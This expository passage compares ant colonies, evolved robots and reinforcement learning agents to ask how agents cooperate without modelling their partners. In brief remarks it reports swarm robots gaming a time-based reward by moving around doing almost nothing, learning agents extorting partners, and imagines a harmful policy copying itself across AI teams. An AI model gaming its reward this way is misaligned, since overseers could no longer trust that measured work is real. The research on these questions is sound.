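Relatedness can't explain this change, and in a colony whose queen mates once it wouldn't predict policing at all. A simple version of the efficiency explanation doesn't fit either, because it predicts the strictest policing in young colonies, where each worker matters most. Moore and Liebig offer two explanations, which could both be true. Egg-laying by workers may harm a young colony so much that no worker gains from it, so there is nothing to police. Or the workers may be unable to tell worker-laid eggs from the queen's.

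The chemistry supports the second possibility. Eggs from established queens have a coating rich in certain short-chained hydrocarbons, waxy compounds that indicate fertility. These made up about 35 percent of the coating on eggs from queens of large colonies, 12 percent on eggs from queens of small colonies, and 3 percent on workers' eggs. The most prominent compound was usually missing from the eggs of workers and young queens. A worker in a young colony that ate every egg without it would eat her own queen's eggs. The workers' sense of smell isn't the problem, because workers from small colonies reliably attacked ants from other colonies, whose scents differ from their own less than queens' and workers' eggs differ in a large colony.

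Part of the response is learned. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, Moore and Liebig (2024) describe a later experiment in which they separated groups of 350 workers from their queens and gave each group queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs for nine weeks. In tests at the start, at most 4 percent of worker-laid eggs survived. By the end, 77 percent survived in groups given worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 percent in groups given queen-laid eggs and 18 percent in groups given none. Workers accepted queen-laid eggs throughout, which suggests an innate response to the queen's signal.

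Ants can police eggs this way without knowing who laid them or why. However, legitimate and illegitimate eggs must differ reliably, and the ants' standard shifts toward whatever they meet most often. AI agents that learned to detect free-riding from the behaviour around them might similarly come to accept it once it was common. Testing them only in small teams could also miss a problem that appears when the team grows.

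### Dividing up the work

Even workers with no conflict have to divide up the tasks. Biologists explain much of this division with response thresholds. Each worker starts a task when a signal, such as the smell of waste, reaches a certain strength, and that strength differs between workers.

Suppose ten ants have different thresholds, from 1 unit of waste for the most sensitive ant to 10 for the least. Each ant that is cleaning removes 1 unit a minute, and 4 new units arrive each minute. Waste builds up to 4 units, then stays level because the four most sensitive ants are cleaning. If the two most sensitive ants die, waste rises to 6 units and the next two join in. The colony ends up with enough cleaners, though no ant knows how many others are cleaning. This fails only if waste arrives faster than all the living ants can remove it.

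Harvester ants in Arizona follow something close to a threshold rule. A forager stays in the nest until she has met enough others coming back with food, as the biologist Deborah Gordon describes in Scientific American's *The Collective Wisdom of Ants* (2016). When seeds are plentiful, foragers return sooner and more ants go out. Gordon and a colleague put glass beads coated with the ants' scent into nests and found that changing how often ants met the beads changed what the colony did. This showed that odour and contact rate carry the information.

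The best rule depends on the environment. Foragers lose water in the desert, so harvester ants stay in the nest by default. Among the roughly 300 colonies that Gordon follows, those with offspring colonies tended to forage less on hot, dry days. Turtle ants live in humid Mexican forest, where foraging is easy, and by default they keep foraging until they meet an ant of another species. A single intruder walking up and down a branch can shut down that part of the trail. Neither default would suit the other environment, and switching would take new natural selection or a designer who knew what had changed.

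### Laying a trail

Ants also coordinate through stigmergy, which *Multi-robot replication of ant collective towing behaviours* describes as communication through modifications to the environment. An ant leaves pheromone on the ground, and ants that arrive later respond to it, even if they never meet the ant that left it. AI agents can coordinate the same way through shared files.

Suppose 100 ants set out for food along two paths, one that takes one minute and one that takes two minutes. Argentine ants leave pheromone both on the way out and on the way back, according to *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants*, so each ant in this example leaves one mark per trip in either direction. The probability that an ant chooses a path is proportional to the square of the number of marks on it, and a mark affects this choice only after the trip that left it is over.

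At the start there are no marks, so 50 ants take each path. After a minute, the 50 on the short path reach the food, find marks only on that path, and go back the same way. After two minutes, they are home and ready to leave again, just as the 50 on the long path reach the food. The short path now has 100 marks and the long one 50. The share of ants that choose the short path is therefore 100²/(100² + 50²), or 80 percent.

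| Minutes | Marks on short path | Marks on long path | Ants choosing the short path next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 80% |
| 3 | 180 | 50 | 93% |
| 4 | 254 | 70 | 93% |
| 5 | 342 | 76 | 95% |

The shorter path collects more marks because ants finish it sooner, and those marks attract more ants, even though no ant compares the two paths. But if a path that took only thirty seconds opened up later, no ant in this example would try it, because it would have no marks. To find a better path, a colony needs some ants that ignore the trail. Repairing a broken trail is easier. When wind breaks a turtle ant trail or Gordon cuts it with scissors, the ants go back to the nearest junction and search from there until they reach the other side.

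Stigmergy can also look like planning. Longhorn crazy ants carry large food items in groups, and *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing* (2025) describes how some of them remove small obstacles from the route before the load arrives, which makes the transport much faster. An ant starts clearing after she finds a fresh pheromone mark left by another ant, and each time she clears something, there is a 25 percent chance that she will keep clearing. She doesn't need to picture the load, its route, or the ants carrying it.

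### Ants and people in the same maze

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) compared the same species with people in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. Both had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, doesn't work. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the team built the maze in different sizes to suit one ant, about 7 ants or about 80, and one person, 6 to 9 people or 26. Some groups of people were not allowed to speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses to hide their faces, so they could communicate only through the load, much as the ants did.

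Larger groups of ants did better. Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, estimates from the charts that very few single ants eventually solved the puzzle, while small groups solved it about half the time and large groups every time. People showed no such improvement. Giancotti estimates that about 60 percent of individuals succeeded in under 13 attempts, compared with 75 percent of groups that could talk and only 17 percent of silent groups. The talking groups discussed each move at length, and the laboratory's summary, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, rates them as no better than their average member. People still beat ants on average, though the best ant groups outperformed the worst human groups.

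Dreyer and colleagues reproduced the ants' performance with simulated ants that follow a short rule. An ant that has just taken hold pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is moving. In a small group, a bump against a wall can send the load off in a random direction, but in a large group many ants would have to change direction at once, so the load slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. The steady movement acts as a short-term memory that no single ant has. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) cites earlier simulations of the same kind of transport that found an ideal group size, at which the group responds most strongly to a newly attached ant that knows the way, so a larger group is not always better.

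The silent people also tended to pull in whatever direction the load was moving. A few started, and the rest quickly joined in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own idea for the one they expected others to choose, which was the most obvious move and usually wrong. If so, guessing what was in other people's minds helped the group to agree but made its choice worse. However, the experiment didn't measure what people thought the others would do, and people at the back of a large load may simply have seen less of the maze.

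The result is also weak evidence about conflict, because everyone wanted the load to move in more or less the same direction and there was no reward for free-riding. The ants were doing a version of something they do in nature, while the silent people couldn't coordinate the way they normally do. A puzzle that required moving away from the nest for a long time would probably have been much harder for the ants.

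### How colonies break down

Some cheats come from inside the colony. Female larvae of some stingless bees develop into miniature queens in cells meant for workers. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill their own mother, whose policing keeps them from reproducing. Most colonies survive this cheating because the cheats stay rare or act when the colony is already near its end.

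The Cape honeybee of South Africa shows what happens when free-riders spread. More than 99 percent of the unfertilised eggs laid by Cape workers develop into females, compared with fewer than 1 percent in other honeybees, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. A Cape worker can therefore produce daughters that are almost copies of herself. Cape workers enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies and lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. The colony loses its queen, the parasites multiply, and the colony eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* traces all the parasites in the host's range to a single worker. Cape parasites have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990, and that worker's clonal descendants now occupy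 about 275,000 square kilometres.

A few free-riders can invade the host colonies. Relatedness doesn't protect the colonies, because the parasites are almost perfectly related to each other and hardly at all to their hosts. Killing a colony doesn't stop the clone either, as long as its members can move on to another. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that queens can suppress the parasites by changing their secretions. A team of AI agents would have a similar weakness if one policy could copy itself to new teams before the damage it did to its current team stopped it.

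Parasitic ant queens exploit the colony's own defences. Ants recognise nestmates by smell, and a newly mated parasitic queen can acquire the host colony's smell. Photographs published with *Novel Worker-Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna* show two parasitic *Lasius* queens seizing and chewing host workers, probably to pick up their odour before entering the nest. Two amateur ant keepers, Taku Shimada and Yuji Tanaka, reproduced this step by keeping such queens overnight with a few host workers and cocoons. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) reports that the intruder could then approach the host queen and spray her with fluid from its abdomen. The workers attacked and killed their own mother, then cared for the parasite's eggs.

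A *Lasius orientalis* queen sprayed the host queen about 15 times over 20 hours, and the workers took four days to kill the host queen. A *Lasius umbratus* queen needed two sprays, and Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* reports that the host queen was dead within half a day. The spray is probably formic acid, which these ants use as an alarm signal, but nobody has yet tested it by itself. Both takeovers were observed in captive colonies, so they don't show how often takeovers succeed in nature. Keizo Takasuka, who wrote up the discovery, points out in Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) that the two parasites evolved separately. The workers' vulnerability to this trick is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one host.

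These colonies fail against a partner that sets out to exploit them. The parasite first fakes the signs that workers use to tell who belongs, then sprays the rightful queen so that the workers treat her as a danger. Stricter enforcement would not help, because the workers are already enforcing, but against the wrong ant. Working out what the parasite wanted might help them, but so would simply remembering where the spray came from. For AI agents, credentials that are hard to forge and a record of who made each report would protect against these deceptions without requiring agents to model each other's minds.

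Army ants' coordination can fail even without an enemy. Each ant follows the trail of the ants ahead, and if a group loses contact with the rest of the column, its leading ants may come across their own trail and follow it. The group then walks in a circle, sometimes until the ants die of exhaustion. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* (Sendova-Franks, Franks and Worley, 2018) lists army ants, fish and caterpillars among the animals that form such mills, and suggests that the behaviour may be useful to marine worms. The ants, however, fail the mildest test, which is recovering from a mistake. Each ant that follows the wrong trail makes it stronger, so adding more ants doesn't help. The crazy ants in the maze mostly avoided endless loops because their load sometimes drifted away from the wall and hit it again somewhere new.

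## Robots and learning agents given no model of their partners

With simulated robots, an experimenter can set both how related the members of a group are and how much an individual gives up to help the others. In an ant colony, nobody can change relatedness while keeping everything else the same, and it is hard to measure what a worker gives up by not laying eggs. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set both values for small simulated wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of *c*, or give it up so that the other seven robots in its group split a reward of *b*.

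### Hamilton's rule in foraging robots

Each robot had six sensors that fed into a neural network with 33 connection weights. Two of the network's outputs set the wheel speeds, and a third determined whether the robot shared. The robots couldn't remember past encounters, and they all looked alike and started from random positions, so they had no way to favour their relatives.

Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by copying robots. Eight copies of one robot gave a relatedness of 1. In a group with six copies of one robot and two unrelated robots, 30 of the 56 possible pairings of a robot with a groupmate are between copies, so relatedness is about 0.54. Each population had 200 groups of eight. Over 500 generations, robots with higher scores passed on their connection weights more often, with some mixing and mutation. The experimenters tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of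 *c* to *b*, running 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

Sharing spread whenever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and stayed rare whenever it was smaller. At the lowest ratio, sharing gave the group a hundred times what the sharer lost, yet unrelated robots hardly shared. Robots with a relatedness of 0.25 shared nearly all their food. When relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, sharing and keeping were equally good, and the amount of sharing drifted to different levels in different populations.

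Hamilton's rule predicted when sharing would evolve, even though the robots violated two assumptions biologists often use to derive it, that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. More than 40 percent of the mutations tested changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter, and in about 59 percent of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. But a shared item was worth the same no matter how many other robots shared, so the experiment can't settle the dispute between van Veelen and his critics about benefits that don't simply add up. The robots also competed across the whole population, the condition under which relatedness helped Griffin's bacteria most.

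Sharing took no further skill either, since a robot that could already deliver food needed only a change in one output to become an altruist. Altruism was harder in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Winfield (2024) describes in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. A robot could push small tokens alone or help others push large ones. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones even though this lowered their own scores.

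More recent work builds Hamilton's rule into the reward instead of relying on it to evolve. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), each learning agent has artificial genes and receives its own reward plus its partner's reward weighted by how similar their genes are. This makes Hamilton's rule the condition for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. As in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, cooperation depends on a designer who can set every agent's reward, and there is no such designer when the agents belong to different companies.

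### Why reciprocity failed to start

Unrelated agents should be able to cooperate if they meet often enough. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, gave simulated robots almost ideal conditions for this. The same two robots foraged together for 20,000 time steps. Every so often one got stuck and turned from green to blue, so its partner could easily see that it needed help. A stuck robot took about 2,000 steps on average to break free by itself, but only about 400 if its partner came within a centimetre and stayed there, losing foraging time.

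André and Nolfi paired every robot with a clone of itself in ten populations and with a random partner in another ten. After 500 generations, the clones helped about four times as often as when their partner was invisible and they could help only by accident. The unrelated robots helped about a seventh as often as they would have by accident. They had evolved to avoid stuck partners, because a robot that bumped into one had trouble getting free.

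André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a "memory" neuron, which registered how often the partner had helped. It started at its maximum, so a robot could begin by helping and stop if the partner didn't help in return, much like tit-for-tat. They ran ten more populations for 2,000 generations. The robots became good foragers, but they didn't help significantly more than robots without a memory, and their help didn't depend on how the partner had behaved.

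The network may have been too simple for reciprocity, or reciprocity may have given the robots no advantage. To test the first possibility, André and Nolfi rewarded robots for helping when the memory neuron was highly active and penalised them for helping when it wasn't. After 1,500 generations, this produced an efficient reciprocator with the same kind of network. A lone reciprocator did worse than selfish robots, but reciprocators did better and spread once they passed a certain share of the population. When André and Nolfi added about one reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs.

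The robots had no gradual route from selfishness to reciprocity. André and Nolfi bred 62 efficient reciprocators that were as similar as possible to a selfish robot. These reciprocators differed from the selfish robot in an average of 25 of their 182 connection weights, and even the closest differed in 15. Each weight was a string of eight binary digits, and each digit had a 1 percent chance of changing per generation. If each of the 15 differences required one particular digit to change, the chance of an offspring getting all 15 changes at once would be 1 in 10³⁰.

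Evolution normally overcomes such odds by improving a behaviour step by step, but here the intermediate steps were harmful. Some robots that had begun to help conditionally were so drawn to their partner that they foraged less, and others collided with it and got stuck. Improving a clumsy form of reciprocity benefits a robot only if enough others already reciprocate, so selection removed these robots before their behaviour could improve.

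This affects how much we can conclude from mathematical models of repeated encounters. Most of these models assume that one mutation turns a defector into a reciprocator, so the first few reciprocators appear easily. When André and Nolfi made the same assumption using the payoffs from their robots, reciprocity evolved too.

André and Nolfi also tried two ways to encourage reciprocity. They started some populations with robots that always helped, but helping disappeared before it could become conditional. In others, they paired robots with clones half of the time for 1,000 generations and then with unrelated partners for another 1,000, but this also failed. They suggest that reciprocity could start more easily where a little helping already benefits the helper and is worth more when others help too, because adjusting to the partner is then an advantage from the beginning.

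AI agents that start from random behaviour and follow only their own rewards may never learn to reciprocate, even where reciprocity would be stable. A designer can overcome this by rewarding conditional help directly or by adding agents that already reciprocate. Both methods worked with the robots, and neither required a model of the partner beyond a record of how often it had helped.

### Coordination is hard even for clones

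Relatedness helped much less in the robot version of the stag hunt in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* (Bernard, André and Bredeche, 2016). Two robots hunted in an arena with 18 prey. A hare was worth 50 to the robot that caught it. A stag was worth 500 to each robot if both were present at the capture, and nothing to a robot that caught it alone. Going for a stag is therefore the better choice if the partner is more than 10 percent likely to join in.

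Bernard and colleagues started with robots that had already evolved to hunt hares. Among unrelated robots, only one of 30 populations hunted stags to any extent, and stags made up less than 30 percent of its catch. When they paired each robot with a clone, four of 30 populations switched to stags and two more hunted mostly stags. In a conventional model with the same payoffs, where a single gene determined which animal an individual hunted, all 30 populations switched.

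The robots that succeeded circled each other, so that each could keep its partner in view while both moved closer to a stag. A robot gains nothing from circling if its partner doesn't do the same. Reducing the number of prey from 18 to 6 made stag hunting more likely to evolve, because with fewer targets two robots more often ended up at the same animal by chance. With 30 prey, stag hunting didn't evolve at all. The environment therefore affects how easily two agents find a way to act together, even when they have no conflict.

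### Predators that learn to divide the work

Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of coordination much more readily. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues trained one, two or three predators to catch a single prey in a square arena within 30 seconds. Each predator had its own neural network and learned separately over a million episodes, treating the others as part of the environment. It received every agent's current position and velocity but had no memory and no component for predicting what a partner would do. In some conditions only the predator that caught the prey earned a reward, and in others all the predators did.

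When the predators could accelerate at least as hard as the prey, a lone predator caught it in 99 percent of episodes, so there was little for partners to add. When they had only 80 percent of the prey's acceleration, a lone predator rarely succeeded, and success rose with each additional predator. More predators would bring more success even if they ignored each other, so Tsutsui and colleagues compared the results with the following prediction for *n* independent hunters:

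success rate of *n* predators = 1 − (1 − success rate of one)*ⁿ*

If one predator succeeded 10 percent of the time, for example, two acting independently would succeed 19 percent of the time and three 27 percent. The slower predators did much better than expected from their solo success rate in every group condition except the one with two predators where only the one that made the catch was rewarded.

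The two predators that did not share a reward both simply chased the prey. Maps of where each predator spent its time closely matched the map for the prey, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. When two predators shared the reward, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.01, because one chased while the other blocked the prey's escape. In one example, the pair with a shared reward caught the prey in 3 seconds, while the pair without one, starting from the same positions, had not caught it after 30 seconds.

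Three predators did about as well without a shared reward as with one. The walls and the other predators' chasing already limited where the prey could go, so a predator could cut off the prey's escape while pursuing its own reward. Whether selfish agents coordinate can therefore depend on how crowded the environment is.

Tsutsui and colleagues also asked ten young men to control the prey with a joystick, for 50 episodes in each condition. Success again rose with the number of predators, although the people moved in ways that put the predators in unfamiliar situations. A lone predator sometimes stayed in one place when it faced a person, but predators in groups rarely did. The human prey escaped less often than the trained prey. The predators still hunted with the teammates they had trained with, so the experiment did not test whether they could cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

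Many researchers have taken a division of roles like this as a sign of advanced cognition in lions and chimpanzees. Tsutsui and colleagues reproduced it with a few hand-written rules. Each predator acted on which of the two was closer to the prey and how far away the prey was. One mainly chased, and the other usually waited near the top or bottom of the arena. Such hunts are therefore weak evidence for mindreading in wolves or in AI agents. The trained predators had nevertheless learned internal representations that reflected their teammate's distance from the prey, even though that distance was not one of their inputs. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they also represented its goals.

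### Rewards that a robot can measure for itself

A shared reward is easy to provide in a simulation, but a robot in a large swarm may have no way of knowing how the whole swarm is doing. In *Swarms can be rational*, Kaminka (2025) proposes a reward based on time. Each robot alternates between working on its task and avoiding collisions with other robots, and it can measure the time it spends on each with its own clock.

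A robot that only maximises its own working time may hold up others. Kaminka's solution is to reward each robot for its contribution, which is the swarm's result with the robot minus an estimate of the result without it. The estimate assumes that without this robot there would have been no collision, so the others would have worked the whole time. The robot's reward for one encounter is then

*βP* − *αC* − (*α* + *β*) × (time the other robots spent avoiding the collision),

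where *P* is the robot's own working time, *C* is the time it spent avoiding the collision, *β* is the value of a second of work and *α* is the loss from a second of avoidance.

Suppose one robot is entering a storage area as another is leaving. The encounter and the work that follows last 20 seconds, and *α* and *β* are both 1.

| | Entering robot pushes in | Entering robot backs off |
|---|---|---|
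| **Entering robot's avoidance and working time** | 4 s, 16 s | 8 s, 12 s |
| **Leaving robot's avoidance and working time** | 12 s, 8 s | 3 s, 17 s |
| **Reward based only on the entering robot's time** | 12 | 4 |
| **Total for both robots** | 8 | 18 |
| **Reward based on the entering robot's contribution** | −12 | −2 |

If the entering robot is rewarded only for its own time, it should push in. Rewarding it for its contribution instead makes backing off better by 10 points, which is exactly how much backing off improves the total for both robots. The robot therefore maximises the total by maximising this reward, without needing to know what the other robot is trying to do.

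In practice the robot can't measure how long the other robot was delayed, so each of Kaminka's robots uses its own average avoidance time as an estimate for every robot it can sense nearby. In this example, that would deduct the same amount from both choices, so pushing in would look better again. Kaminka acknowledges that the estimate has no formal basis and that nobody has proved that robots learning separately this way will reach the best result for the swarm.

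The results have still been good. Over 15 years of experiments, including real robots collecting cans and simulated robots in a warehouse, robots that learned from time-based rewards did better than robots with hand-tuned collision avoidance. Rewards that accounted for a robot's effect on others worked better than earlier ones that didn't. The learning problem was simple because the robots only had to choose between ready-made avoidance routines. Physically identical robots usually ended up specialising in different routines. In some cases, though, robots learned to move around doing almost nothing, because the reward counted time at work even when the work was ineffective. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) likewise notes that rewards based on a robot's own time are generally not aligned with the swarm's interest, while rewards based on its contribution are.

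A robot may help its group by doing less work. In *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2025), robots digging in a narrow tunnel each learned from their own collisions and from rough estimates of the tunnel's length. Some learned to give up and dig less, which reduced clogging. Anyone who measured only how much each robot dug would have mistaken these robots for free-riders.

### Contracts between selfish learners

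Agents with separate rewards can also cooperate if they can make binding agreements. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the contract might be that a defector pays the other player 1.5:

| | Own payoff without the contract | Own payoff with the contract |
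|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | −1 | −1 |
| **Only the partner defects** | −3 | −1.5 |
| **Only the agent itself defects** | 0 | −1.5 |
| **Both defect** | −2 | −2 |

With the contract, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. A selfish agent has reason to accept it, because without it both agents would defect and each get −2 instead of −1. Unlike a promise to cooperate, the contract leaves every action open and changes only the rewards.

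Christoffersen and colleagues proved that such contracts can remove any social dilemma if every agent can observe the full state of the game, contracts can attach a large enough payment to any action in any situation, and only one agent may propose contracts. Under these conditions, every outcome in which no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point gives the highest possible total reward. However, the proposer keeps the whole gain. In the example above, it could also ask for a payment of 1 on signing, which would raise its own payoff to 0 and leave its partner with −2, the same as without a contract. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can make proposals.

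They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Removing waste earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars can pay them to let it through.

With a standard learning algorithm, contracts worked in the simpler games but did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. An agent can't judge whether to accept a contract until it has learned how everyone will behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, agents trained this way earned at least as much total reward as a single controller choosing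 every agent's actions, except in a harvesting game with two agents, who had so much space that they barely competed. Letting agents give each other reward without a contract worked less well, because an agent that has already received help has no reason to give reward in return.

The agents learned to value contracts from their own rewards, so nobody had to give them a model of why others accepted or refused. But the designers supplied much of the social understanding. They chose the kind of contract available in each game, and they already knew that selfish agents would neglect cleaning the river. The agents also couldn't break a contract, because it changed their rewards directly. Contracts between agents from different companies, including language models, would need someone to detect violations and collect payments.

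### Many environments in place of many partners

The hunting predators and the contract-signing agents had trained with their partners, but a stranger may have learned different habits. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. An agent that trains with a copy of itself might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down. If its new partner has learned the opposite, both go to the same square.

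The usual remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Jha and colleagues instead trained each agent only with a copy of itself, but moved the starting positions and the green squares every time, so that a habit like "red goes up" was of little use. They then paired agents from separate training runs in a layout that none of them had trained on. The agents scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adaptable partner would achieve. When there was a second pair of squares that the agents could use, the score fell to 0.404, because agents that haven't trained together find it harder to settle on the same solution when a task has more equally good ones. Training with many partners did even worse in that case, at 0.251.

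Jha and colleagues repeated the test in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food together. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen with varied partner behaviour scored zero, while agents trained across many kitchens could cooperate. This suggests that an agent is easier to work with when it has learned the task in general, not just one way of doing it.

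They also tested the agents with 80 people in two kitchens. Agents from the varied training had never seen these kitchens but scored higher than agents trained there with many partners. They scored lower than agents trained there with E3T, a rival method. People nevertheless rated the agents from the varied training as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person can lower the score if the person is using a poor strategy.

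E3T's higher score could come from its network for predicting what its partner will do, but it could also come from its familiarity with the kitchens or from the random moves that its training adds to the partner's behaviour. When Jha and colleagues combined E3T with varied kitchens, the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from about 131 to 28. They think the added randomness made learning harder and that the combination would need a larger network and longer training.

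In all these games, both agents wanted the same outcome, so the results provide little evidence about cooperation with partners that free-ride. The agents from the varied training may also have learned to model their partners. Jha and colleagues gave them a memory of earlier moves in the same game, which could let them work out a partner's habits. Agents without this memory failed to learn properly, even though they trained only with copies of themselves. The memory may have helped agents infer what their partner was doing, or it may just have helped them learn the task.

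## What happens when partner inference is removed from learning agents

Researchers can test whether learning agents depend on partner inference by removing it, or making it unnecessary, and retraining the agents. The most informative such experiment came from research on opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its partner learns.

### Allowing for how a partner learns

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary reinforcement learners usually end up defecting, because each responds to the other's current behaviour and ignores how its own behaviour affects what the other learns. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced "learning with opponent-learning awareness" (LOLA) to correct this.

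Suppose the neural networks of agents 1 and 2 have settings *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) is agent 1's expected return. An ordinary learner adjusts *θ*₁ to raise *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). A LOLA agent looks one learning step ahead, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, describe, and raises

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂),

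where Δ*θ*₂ is the change that agent 2 is about to make to increase its own return. That change depends on how agent 1 behaves. If agent 1 returns cooperation, agent 2's next step will be toward cooperating, and agent 1 gains from it. Agents that allow for each other's learning can therefore reach mutual cooperation where ordinary learners defect.

In its original form, LOLA needs access to the parameters of its partner's network, which one company is unlikely to share with another. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, write that methods like LOLA also assume the partner follows a particular learning rule, and that this assumption becomes inconsistent when the partner is shaping its opponent too. Some later methods let a slow learner play through many updates of a fast one, but somebody has to decide in advance which agent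 learns slowly and which learns fast.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues found that agents can learn to cooperate without any of these mechanisms. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing, so they had to work it out from the moves.

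The researchers tried two learning algorithms: advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method, and predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they developed themselves. PPI trains a network to predict everything that happens in a game, including the partner's moves. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the action that turns out better. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

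To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in three steps. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner and find the best reply within a single game. The network's parameters stayed the same during the game, but the agent used its memory of earlier rounds to adjust its behaviour. For example, the best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to defect and earn 2 per round, while the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate and earn 1, at least until the last round.

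They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gain. A simple extortioner might cooperate 60 percent of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average in the next round. The partner's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time, which gains it 0.2 per round and the extortioner 1.4. The frozen agent was vulnerable because it was good at finding best replies; extortion would not have worked on a partner that always defected.

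In the third step, two extortioners trained against each other. In the simple example, each faces a partner that makes cooperating worthwhile, so each gains by cooperating more than 60 percent of the time. If both reach 100 percent, they are playing tit-for-tat and earn 1 each. The PPI agents moved in this direction both within games, as they adapted to each other, and over training. The A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection, depending on their random starting point. The evidence for this last step is therefore stronger for PPI than for A2C, the standard algorithm.

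When the agents train with both kinds of partner, all three steps happen together. Playing against fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, so other learners benefit from shaping them. Partway through training, agents of both types tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as it went on. When the partner turned out to be a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate, they mostly defected.

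### Two changes that ended cooperation

Weis and colleagues then repeated the training with one change at a time. In one version, they told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing. In another, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents only ever met another learner. Each change led to mutual defection with both A2C and PPI.

The agents that defected after being told who their partner was had more information than the ones that cooperated. Against a fixed strategy, they received all of its probabilities. Against another learner, they received a row of zeros, which identified the partner as a learner but not how it would play. The label probably let an agent keep two separate ways of playing. It could look up the best reply to a fixed strategy, and it no longer had to test a learner's responses and adjust to them during the game. Without that adjustment, neither learner could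 shape the other, so they were in the same position as two ordinary learners. Cooperation evidently depended on having to infer who the partner was, and being told did not have the same effect. But the agents never received a learning partner's full strategy, so the experiment doesn't show that well-informed agents would defect.

Removing the fixed strategies changed the training environment but not the agents' design. The agents still had a memory and could have used it to study their partner, but they had no reason to because there was only one partner to learn about. For PPI, the researchers also had to change the network's initial prediction training from games between fixed strategies to random moves. That change can't fully explain the defection, since A2C has no such preliminary stage and its agents defected too.

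The agents cooperated only when they had to work out whom they were dealing with, which supports the view that dependable cooperation requires social understanding. People who think incentives and the environment are enough can answer that nobody designed a partner model or rewarded cooperation, and that the experimenters turned cooperation on and off by choosing who the agents trained with. Both descriptions fit, because the environment produced the cooperation, apparently by making partner inference worth learning.

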